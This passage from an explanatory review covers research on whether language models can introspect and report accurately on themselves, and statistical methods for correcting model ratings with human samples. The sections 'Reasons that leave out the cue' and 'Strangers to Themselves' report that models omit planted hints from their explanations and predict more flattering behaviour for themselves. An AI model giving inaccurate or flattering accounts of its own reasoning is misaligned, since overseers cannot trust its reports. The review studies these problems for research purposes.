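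The model did much better when asked which of ten sentences had been altered by an injection. It picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, and a general push towards answering YES can't help it choose between sentences. It succeeded only when the injection was in an early layer.

A model's denial is weak evidence too. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that normally denied any injection, although the logit lens showed clear signs of detection before the last layers. Adding a document that argued AI introspection is possible raised the model's sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, with almost no increase in false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) may explain such denials. It traces detection to a circuit in which late-layer features promote "No" by default, and the model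 can report an injection only if the injection suppresses those features.

### What these reports are sensitive to

A model can detect a disturbance without identifying it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on two of the largest open-weight models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of usable responses at the best layer, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Its wrong answers were "apple" 74.8% of the time. If self-reports about ratings work similarly, a model might correctly report that something about an email stood out and then guess a common reason.

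Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether the models detect interventions. They added trials in which the prompt, rather than a change to the activations, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often classified these trials as injections, even when the instructions explained the difference. The models may therefore be detecting that something is odd, whatever the cause.

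The planted states are also unusually easy to find. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*) altered one of nine sentences by injecting a vector four times as long as a typical activation vector. They compared a probe's guess about which sentence was altered with the model's own one-digit answer as OLMo 3 32B went through training. Early in training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was at chance (11.1%). By the end of base training, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. But the probe already scored 37.2% when the network's weights were still random, so much of the signal it detects comes from the architecture. A model can probably report such a large change more easily than a mild preference about an email.

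Even these reports depend on the answer format. Zou, Sun and colleagues (*A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, 2026) asked models which of ten positions had been altered, with "none" as an option, and read only the first token of the answer. With the digits in order, Llama 3.1 8B found the right position 72% of the time and correctly answered "none" in 70% of runs without an injection. Shuffling which digit stood for which position cut these figures to 36% and 13%. In all three models tested, some attention heads influenced whether the model reported a change and others influenced which position it named. This is good evidence that the altered activations causally influence the answer, but the answer can still be unreliable.

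### Can a model predict itself better than others can?

Researchers can also test self-knowledge without planting anything. If a model has privileged access to itself, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model with the same outside information. *Looking Inward* (2024) reported that models trained to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the answer's second character, did better than other models trained on the same facts. But self-prediction failed for some properties of longer answers, and models had no advantage in predicting whether a hint would sway them.

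Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, replied with a test that required no extra training. They measured which of two sentences a model found more probable, then asked it to answer "1" or "2" for which was better English. Across 21 models, the two methods agreed with a kappa of only about 0.25. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched the probabilities of a closely related model, such as a copy trained from a different random start. The test assumes that the probabilities are the judgement the answer should report. But in the larger models the answers were more accurate than the probabilities, so a mismatch doesn't always mean that the answer misreports a better judgement inside the model.

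A model's seemingly accurate report about itself can also rest on clues in the visible text. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) argues that a model which correctly inferred its own sampling temperature showed a minimal form of introspection. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025), four models wrote a sentence and then reported their temperature as HIGH or LOW. They nearly always answered HIGH after writing a "crazy" sentence and LOW after a "factual" one, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than other models were at judging it for them.

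Later results still conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helped predict its other behaviour more than an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer. However, the comparison models all came from other families, so the advantage might partly reflect similarities between models in the same family. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports privileged access in frontier models, but their performance doesn't carry over easily between tasks. By contrast, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other, and found that each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

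The broadest test is by Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured how often 12 models or model settings did things such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, across nine evaluations. They then asked each model to predict its own rates in different situations. For comparison, they asked the same model about "capable AI agents in general" and also used what the other models had predicted about themselves. These are the average correlations with the target model's real behaviour:

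| Source of the prediction | Given a description | Given the exact test items |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Averaging removes some noise from the bottom row, but a comparison without averaging gives much the same result. When a model was given the exact items, its predictions correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models.

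A null result like this would mean little if all models behaved alike. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the measurable variation was specific to each model. If $r$ is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average of the others, and $c$ is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows, that share is

$$1 - \left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

With $r = 0.6$ and $c = 0.9$, it would be 56%. The actual estimates ranged from about 4%, for which school subjects are hard for a model, to about 97%, for some tests of whether agents follow company policies. So in many of the tests, information about the particular model could have improved its predictions about itself. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. Where a high rate was harmful, models predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Frontier models were not detectably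 better than smaller ones at predicting their own rates.

### Twenty-five models fill in a questionnaire

Personality questionnaires ask for this kind of general self-description, usually as a number from 1 to 5. If a model's answers match its behaviour poorly, that might only mean that human traits such as extraversion don't suit language models. To avoid this problem, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about habits in which models are known to differ, such as refusing too readily or adding unwanted disclaimers. Most were statements to rate from 1 to 5, and the rest described scenarios with four options. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation.

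The answers fell into five factors: responsiveness (adapting to and engaging with the user), deference (staying in scope and withholding judgement), guardedness (caution and refusals), boldness (original and confident opinions) and verbosity (disclaimers, preambles and offers of more help).

To measure behaviour, Contreras gave the models 20 ordinary user requests, five times each, which produced 2,500 responses. Three model judges rated all of them on the five factors, and 151 people rated a subset of 300. These are the correlations across the 25 models:

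| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09. Noise in the human ratings lowers this figure, but not enough to hide a strong relationship. If the human ratings have reliability $\rho$, even a perfect self-report could correlate with them at only about $\sqrt{\rho}$. People were fairly consistent about which models were guarded ($\rho$ = 0.62), so the limit for that trait was about 0.79, but the observed correlation was −0.14.

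Verbosity did best, but the estimate is imprecise because it rests on 25 models. Self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12). The questionnaire had high internal consistency, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93 for every factor, but statements and scenarios about the same habit ranked the models in unrelated orders.

For responsiveness, models' self-reports agreed much better with the model judges' ratings than with people's. The difference was only just significant in a single uncorrected test. If it holds up, a company that used model judges to check self-reports would conclude that the reports were accurate when human users might disagree.

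These failures are consistent with the successes with injected concepts, because the two kinds of test depend on different information. An injected concept is present in the activations while the model answers. How often a model gives in to pressure is a fact about many conversations, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single run of the network represents it. They think models instead answer from an impression of AI assistants learned from text. If they are right, a model is more likely to give an informative answer to "How polite did you find this email?" than to "Are you a strict rater?"

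### Comparing a self-rating with a probe

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested whether a model's rating of itself in the moment reflects a measurable state. They had eight open-weight models (1 to 27 billion parameters) hold 100 conversations each. After every turn, they asked the model in a separate branch to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was "right now". They took the expected value over the ten digits, as is common with simulated raters. They also trained probes for the four states on responses written under instructions to act happy or sad, for example.

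The ratings were only weakly related to the probe readings from the response just before the question. Over the ten turns, average ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose while the corresponding probe readings fell. The ratings were more closely related to readings taken at the start of the answer. Where the relationship was positive and significant, readings from before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings, and readings from the start of the answer explained 13.6%.

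Asking the question moved the probe readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the start of an ordinary reply. A question about the length of the previous response moved them just as far. These shifts may be less meaningful than their size suggests, because the researchers trained the probes on ordinary prose, and the position before a forced digit is a very different context. The later readings also come from the same computation that produces the rating, so they may partly reflect the coming digit.

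Steering along a probe's direction moved the ratings by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average, so the ratings were connected to the activations. But a rating was most closely related to the probe for the state being rated in only 9 of 32 cases, and picking one of the four probes at random would give 8. A model's ratings of itself also correlated almost as strongly with its ratings of the user as with its ratings of "the assistant". A self-rating can therefore depend on an internal state and still be a poor measure of the state named in the question. Larger models' ratings were no more specific to the named state.

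### Reasons that leave out the cue

A judge's explanation of its verdict may also leave out what influenced it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which the correct option was always listed first in the examples. The models picked up the pattern, but their explanations generally gave other reasons. In later work by Chen and colleagues, models used hints planted in the prompt but mentioned them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

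Those experiments used question answering, so they don't show how often judges leave such cues out of their explanations. Judges could do so too, since a note about other reviewers' opinions can lower a judge's score, and planted labels on summaries led judges to write explanations that fitted the labels. A researcher could measure this by running a judge with and without a cue and counting how many explanations mention the cue when the verdict changes. Repeated runs without the cue would show how many verdicts change anyway.

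A model may leave the cue out of its explanation without lying, since it may have no usable record of what influenced its verdict. That would fit the finding in *Looking Inward* that a model can't predict how hints will affect it any better than other models can.

### Estimating correctness without asking

A researcher who only wants to know which answers are likely to be wrong may not need the model's own report. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) introduces Gnosis, a small network that estimates the chance that an answer is correct from the model's final-layer activations and attention patterns over the whole response, without changing the model. With Qwen3 1.7B, Gnosis had an AUC of 0.95 on competition mathematics, 0.87 on trivia and 0.80 on academic questions. A simpler probe reached 0.86, 0.71 and 0.69 on the same tasks.

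This is an outside measurement rather than a report by the model, although the paper talks of self-awareness. The signal may also be available from other models. The version built on the 1.7-billion-parameter model checked mathematics answers from a related 4-billion-parameter model with an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.96 for a version built on the larger model itself.

Ghasemabadi and Niu compared Gnosis with token probabilities and separate judge models, but not with stated confidence. The closest comparison for judges is the earlier test of predicting whether swapping two responses would change a verdict. In that test, probes did better than a predictor that included the judge's stated confidence. Gnosis would be hard to adapt to politeness judgements because it has to be trained on answers labelled as correct or incorrect.

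### Answering as somebody else

A persona prompt makes it unclear whose judgement a self-report describes. Suppose a researcher tells a model to answer as a 55-year-old office manager, and it calls an email impolite. If most such managers would agree, the answer is a good prediction, but it doesn't show whether the model would call the email impolite without the persona. A good simulation should often differ from the model's own answer.

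Follow-up questions such as "How sure are you?" are even harder to interpret, because the reply is a single number that could measure any of three things. If half of all managers are very sure the email is rude and the other half are equally sure it's fine, a model playing one of them should report high confidence. If the model is instead reporting the chance that it guessed a random manager's answer correctly, it should give 50%. It could also be reporting confidence in its own view of the email, which could be any number.

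A model's activations don't necessarily show whether a judgement is its own. Martorell and Bianchi cite work in which emotion probes tracked the emotions of any character in a text, not just the model's. If a probe detects disapproval while the model plays the manager, the disapproval may be the manager's.

A model's report about a role it plays can still be accurate, and can even share a cause with the behaviour it describes. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to choose products for 100 fictitious characters. Each character had weights for five attributes, such as the noise and price of a washing machine. The training data contained choices but never stated the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to report the weights, then compared its answers with the weights implied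 by its choices.

Partway through training, the model's choices correlated with the hidden weights at 0.82, but its reported weights correlated with its choices at only 0.25. With more training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. The researchers then compared 32 pairs of models that made similar choices but differed in how accurately they reported the weights behind them. In the more accurate models, the parts of the network that mattered for choosing overlapped more with those that mattered for reporting (a similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the less accurate models).

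This is some of the best evidence for limited introspective access, because the weights were random and the model couldn't have guessed them from common sense. It also shows why whether a model can report the preferences behind its choices is a separate question from whether those preferences are its own. The model accurately reported how it chose washing machines for Gregor Samsa, but that doesn't show what it would choose when it isn't choosing for a character.

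Dropping the persona helps, but it doesn't guarantee a view specific to the model. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that much of a model's description of itself would be equally true of other AI assistants. A researcher who wants both a prediction and the model's own assessment should at least ask for them in separate conversations, so the model can't copy one answer from the other.

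## Correcting model ratings with a sample of human ratings

A model's ratings can help a researcher estimate what share of emails people would call polite, even if the model is wrong about many individual emails. To do this, she needs people to rate some of the same emails so that she can measure the model's errors.

A researcher can use the human ratings in two ways. The first, which Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) call heuristic validation in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, is to show that the model's answers resemble people's on some items, then treat the two as interchangeable on the rest. The second is statistical calibration, in which she assumes that the model makes mistakes, estimates them from the human ratings and adjusts her result. The paper is about simulated participants in surveys and experiments, but Jessica Hullman writes in a comment under her blog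 post *Validating language models as study participants* that the same conditions apply when models rate texts.

### What it takes for ratings to be interchangeable

Hullman and colleagues take two conditions for interchangeability from econometrics. The first is that the model's training data must not contain the items. If the model has seen the test items but not the items the researcher cares about, its agreement with people on the test will be too high. Developers of the largest models don't publish their training data, so in practice a researcher has to use items written after the training cut-off.

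The second condition is that the model's errors must not distort the averages on which the researcher's conclusion depends. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Suppose people call half of the managers' emails polite and half of the junior staff's. The model is right about 90% of the emails in each group, but its errors are all false Yeses for managers and all false Noes for junior staff. It then rates 60% of managers' emails and 40% of junior staff's as polite. Its overall figure of 50% is correct, but its ratings show a 20-point gap between the groups that is absent from the human ratings.

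In a simulation that Hullman and colleagues cite, labels that were 90% accurate produced a regression estimate with a bias of roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. They also cite a comparison with 156 published experiments, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Hullman and colleagues accept heuristic validation for exploratory work, such as choosing which hypotheses to test on people, but not for confirming those hypotheses.

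### Subtracting the average error

The best-known form of statistical calibration is prediction-powered inference. To estimate an average, the researcher takes the model's average over all items and subtracts its average error on the items that people also rated:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{Y}_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (\hat{Y}_j - Y_j)$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the model's rating, $Y$ is the human rating, $N$ is the number of items that only the model rated, and $n$ is the number that both the model and humans rated.

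Suppose the model says Yes to 62% of 10,000 emails. The researcher picks another 200 at random and has people rate them too:

| | Model: Yes | Model: No |
|---|---|---|
| People: Yes | 90 | 10 |
| People: No | 30 | 70 |

On these 200 emails, 60% of the model's ratings are Yes, compared with 50% of the human ratings, so the model's rate is 10 points too high. The corrected estimate is 62 − 10 = 52%.

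Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of this estimate for Yes/No ratings. If $p$ is the model's share of Yes answers, and $a$ and $b$ are the shares of items with a false Yes and a false No, it is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{a + b - (a-b)^2}{n} = \frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.15 + 0.05 - 0.10^2}{200} \approx 0.00097$$

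The standard error is the square root of the variance, about 3.1 percentage points. The 200 human ratings alone would have given an estimate of 50% with a standard error of 3.5 points. The 10,000 model ratings therefore add about as much information as 57 more human ratings.

The model's uncorrected figure is much less accurate than it looks, even though the gain from correcting it may seem small. Its standard error is only half a point, so a researcher who treated the model's answers as human ones would wrongly report 62%, give or take one point.

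### Why the gain depends on correlation

The same estimate can be written another way, which makes it easier to see what the model contributes:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar{Y}_n + \lambda\left(\bar{\hat{Y}}_N - \bar{\hat{Y}}_n\right)$$

The first term is the human average on the 200 emails. The bracket is the model's average on the 10,000 emails minus its average on the 200. The model's output was Yes for 62% of the large set and 60% of the small one, which suggests that the 200 emails are slightly less polite than the rest and that the human figure of 50% is probably a little low. How far to raise it depends on how closely the model's ratings follow people's. With $\lambda = 1$, the researcher adds the full two points and gets the 52% from before, while with $\lambda = 0$ she ignores the model's ratings and keeps the 50%.

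The weight that minimizes the variance in this example is about 0.61. It gives an estimate of 51.2% with a standard error of 2.8 points. When model ratings are plentiful, the best weight reduces the variance of the human-only estimate to

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}(1 - r^2)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the human ratings and $r$ is the correlation between the two sets. The correlation in the table is 0.61, so the 200 human ratings become worth about 320. At a correlation of 0.9 they would be worth over 1,000, and at 0.2 only 208.

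The subtraction completely removes a constant error, so a judge that scored every email exactly one point too high would be as useful as a perfect one. Errors that vary from email to email make the corrected estimate less precise. With a fixed weight of 1, they can make it less precise than the human ratings alone.

Studies of simulated participants have found small gains. In one that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones gave, at best, the precision of 11,275 human decisions. Another study, with 100 human survey responses, found a gain of up to 14%. Better models should help, but people sometimes answer the same question differently on different days, and no model can predict that. Hullman expects larger gains for ratings of texts, where researchers have usually already tried to reduce disagreement among raters.

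The correction becomes unreliable with very few human ratings. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that prediction-powered inference can then do worse than ordinary statistics, and its software does not report corrected results when there are fewer than 15 labelled items. In about 3.7 million simulated trials with no real effect, the paper's nine corrected tests controlled their false-positive rates.

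### When the correction is wrong

The method assumes that the labelled items come from the same population as the rest. Suppose the researcher reuses her 10-point correction at a second company, where people would call only 20% of emails polite. The model still outputs Yes for 90% of polite emails and 30% of impolite ones, so it outputs Yes for 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42% of all emails. The corrected estimate is 32%, far above the true 20%. The correction is too small because the model makes more false-Yes errors when more of the emails are impolite.

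Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an older formula from medical testing that avoids this problem. If $q_1$ is the share of polite emails that the model calls polite and $q_0$ is the share of impolite emails that it calls impolite, then

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.42 + 0.7 - 1}{0.7 + 0.9 - 1} = 0.20$$

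This is exactly right, but only because the model's error rates were the same at both companies. If the second company's staff are more sarcastic and the model outputs Yes for 50% of their impolite emails, the formula gives 47% and the simple subtraction gives 48%. The formula is also less precise. At the first company its standard error would be about 4.5 points, larger than that from the human ratings alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the formula in large samples when the populations match.

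This happened with Lin's depression raters. Subtracting their average error on one set of interviews made them flag too few people in the next set. The safest response is to collect some new human ratings whenever the population changes.

The labelled items must also be a random sample, or be drawn with known probabilities that the analysis takes into account. A researcher who sends people only the emails that look difficult will overestimate the model's usual error. If she tries 20 prompts on the 200 emails and keeps the one that matches people best, the error she measures will be too small, because part of the match is luck. She should choose the prompt using one set of labelled emails and estimate the correction using another.

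A corrected estimate can only be as good as the human ratings behind it. If people had to pick Yes or No, it estimates how often people would pick Yes, and a researcher who wants to know how many would accept either answer needs response sets. Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, is more concerned about tired or careless human raters, and cites an estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers use language models to do such tasks. Hansen proposes a check that needs no human ratings, in which a model writes new texts from the label and these are compared with the original. This could expose labels that capture little about a text. But a model that consistently confused politeness with formality could pass, because it would write formal emails for the label "polite" and then label them polite, so a researcher studying what people think still needs to ask some of them.

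### Is the model as good as another person?

A researcher who needs a rating for each item, rather than an average, may want to know whether a model can replace human raters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a test for this, which requires at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one person at a time. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have rated 100 emails, and the researcher leaves out Ann. For each email, the researcher checks whether the model or Ann agrees more closely with Ben and Cara. Say the model is closer on 12 emails, Ann is closer on 15 and they tie on 73. If ties count for both, the model is at least as good as Ann on 85% of emails, and she is at least as good as the model on 88%.

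Because the model is cheaper, the test allows it to be somewhat worse than the human raters. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.1 when those raters are crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts. A t-test checks whether Ann's lead of 0.03 is significantly smaller than the allowance. With an allowance of 0.1 it isn't ($p \approx 0.09$), but with 0.2 it is ($p < 0.001$). The researcher repeats this for Ben and Cara, corrects for having run several tests, and accepts the model if it passes against at least half of the raters. The same ratings can therefore justify replacing experts but not crowd workers. This makes sense as a decision about cost, but it doesn't show that the model is as good as an expert.

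On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models from 2024 passed the test with at least one prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the source of the well-known 80% agreement figure. Failing doesn't prove that a model is worse than people, because the test may have too few items.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea for datasets in which different people rated different items. The test repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the model's and checks how far agreement falls. It allows disagreement to grow by 10%, so agreement of 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha may fall to 0.56. Of 201 combinations of model and dataset, 35% passed with a standard reasoning prompt and 47% with each model's best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets. No model passed on a dataset about persuasion, where agreement fell from 0.31 to at best 0.18.

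One of the image datasets also had correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could use them to check the test. It accepted 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people and none of the 36 that were less accurate. The test is unreliable when people hardly agree, because a bad rater then has little agreement to reduce. In simulations, a rater that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, and the researchers recommend the test only when agreement is above 0.2. A model can also pass when its ratings don't reflect the views of a minority of raters who see things differently.

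### Leaving uncertain items to people

A model that isn't good enough to rate every item may still be good enough to rate the easy ones. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) accepts a model's verdict only when its confidence is above a threshold, which is set using items that people have rated. The method starts with the threshold at the highest confidence and lowers it step by step, each time computing an upper limit on the model's rate of disagreement with the human majority. It stops before that limit exceeds a target rate. If new items come from the same population, the disagreement rate among accepted verdicts will stay within the target with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

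The judge's token probabilities are a poor measure of confidence. GPT-4's probabilities overstated its agreement with people, with an average calibration error of about 22 points on one benchmark. Jung and colleagues instead prompted the judge five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averaged the probabilities. This cut the error to under 10 points.

One system had cheaper models judge each pair of summaries first and used GPT-4 only when their confidence was too low. With 500 human-labelled pairs and a target of 90% agreement with human ratings, it accepted 56% of verdicts and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever its confidence was at least 0.9 met the target in only 42% of splits. These models are old, but the guarantee of agreement doesn't depend on which model is used. A better judge would let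 the researcher accept more verdicts.

Jung and colleagues found that the system tended to abstain from judging pairs that people also found subjective, whereas with the news summaries described earlier, models and people had trouble with different items. Examples of real people's disagreements may have helped the system do this. The guarantee covers the accepted items as a whole, so agreement could still be poor for one group of writers. The researcher also can't estimate the share of polite emails from the accepted ones alone, because clear-cut emails may be polite more often than doubtful ones.

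### How analysts' choices change the conclusion

All these methods start from one model and one prompt, and the researcher usually could have chosen others. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much this choice matters. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science, using several prompts for each task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the models' labels and with human labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

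Labels from the best models led to a different conclusion from the human labels about 31% of the time. The rate was about 50% for the smallest models, compared with 53% for random labels. These rates average the risk of finding a false effect with the risk of missing or reversing a real one. Some of the mismatches are less serious because a tiny change in the data can change whether a borderline result is statistically significant. But errors remained common even for results far from the significance threshold.

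A dishonest researcher could mislead much more by choosing the model and prompt that gave the desired result. Where the human labels showed no effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect in 94% of cases. Where there was a real effect, at least one combination reversed it in 68% of cases. Restricting the choice to the seven best models still allowed a false effect in about 70% of cases. Passing Calderon and colleagues' test did not guarantee correct conclusions either.

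Baumann and colleagues also tested two statistical corrections. These reduced false positives to roughly the intended rate, but the rate of missed real effects was up to 60 percentage points higher than with uncorrected labels. Much of that increase comes from accounting for uncertainty that the uncorrected analysis ignores when it treats thousands of faulty labels as correct. On average, 1,000 human labels used alone did better than any method that added model labels. This is surprising because, in theory, giving the model labels a well-chosen weight should make the combination at least as precise as the human labels alone. For a simple average, one of the corrections is equivalent to fixing that weight at 1, which can make the estimate worse when the model is weak. The other correction tunes its weight, so the fixed weight can't fully explain the result.

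Simulated respondents give analysts the same freedom. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) simulated 85 people's answers to two psychological questionnaires in 252 ways, varying the model, its settings, the personal details in the prompt and whether it answered the questions together or one at a time. Set-ups that ranked people well often did badly at matching the spread of answers or the correlation between the questionnaires. Cummins also reran one of the studies in *Out of One, Many* with 66 set-ups. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so a researcher could have used the same data to argue for or against silicon samples.

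### What a study should report

Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models, prompts and selection rules before the analysis, and report every combination they tried. Showing how the conclusion varies across reasonable combinations is more informative than defending one. Readers also need the exact model version, the full prompt, the readout and, for forced answers, the compliance rate.

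The human ratings need as much detail: who gave them, how many people rated each item, how well they agreed and how the researcher picked the items. For the email study, the main result could fit in a few sentences:

The model rated 62% of 10,000 emails as polite. Of another 200 emails, chosen at random and not used to develop the prompt, people and the model both rated 90 as polite and 70 as not polite. The model alone rated 30 as polite, and people alone rated 10 as polite. The model's rate in this sample was therefore 10 percentage points higher than people's, and subtracting that difference from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 52% (95% confidence interval 46% to 58%).

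A study that compares managers with junior staff should give those four counts for each group, because a single table would hide the 20-point gap in the earlier invented example. Publishing the individual human and model ratings would let other researchers apply a different correction or check groups that the study didn't consider.
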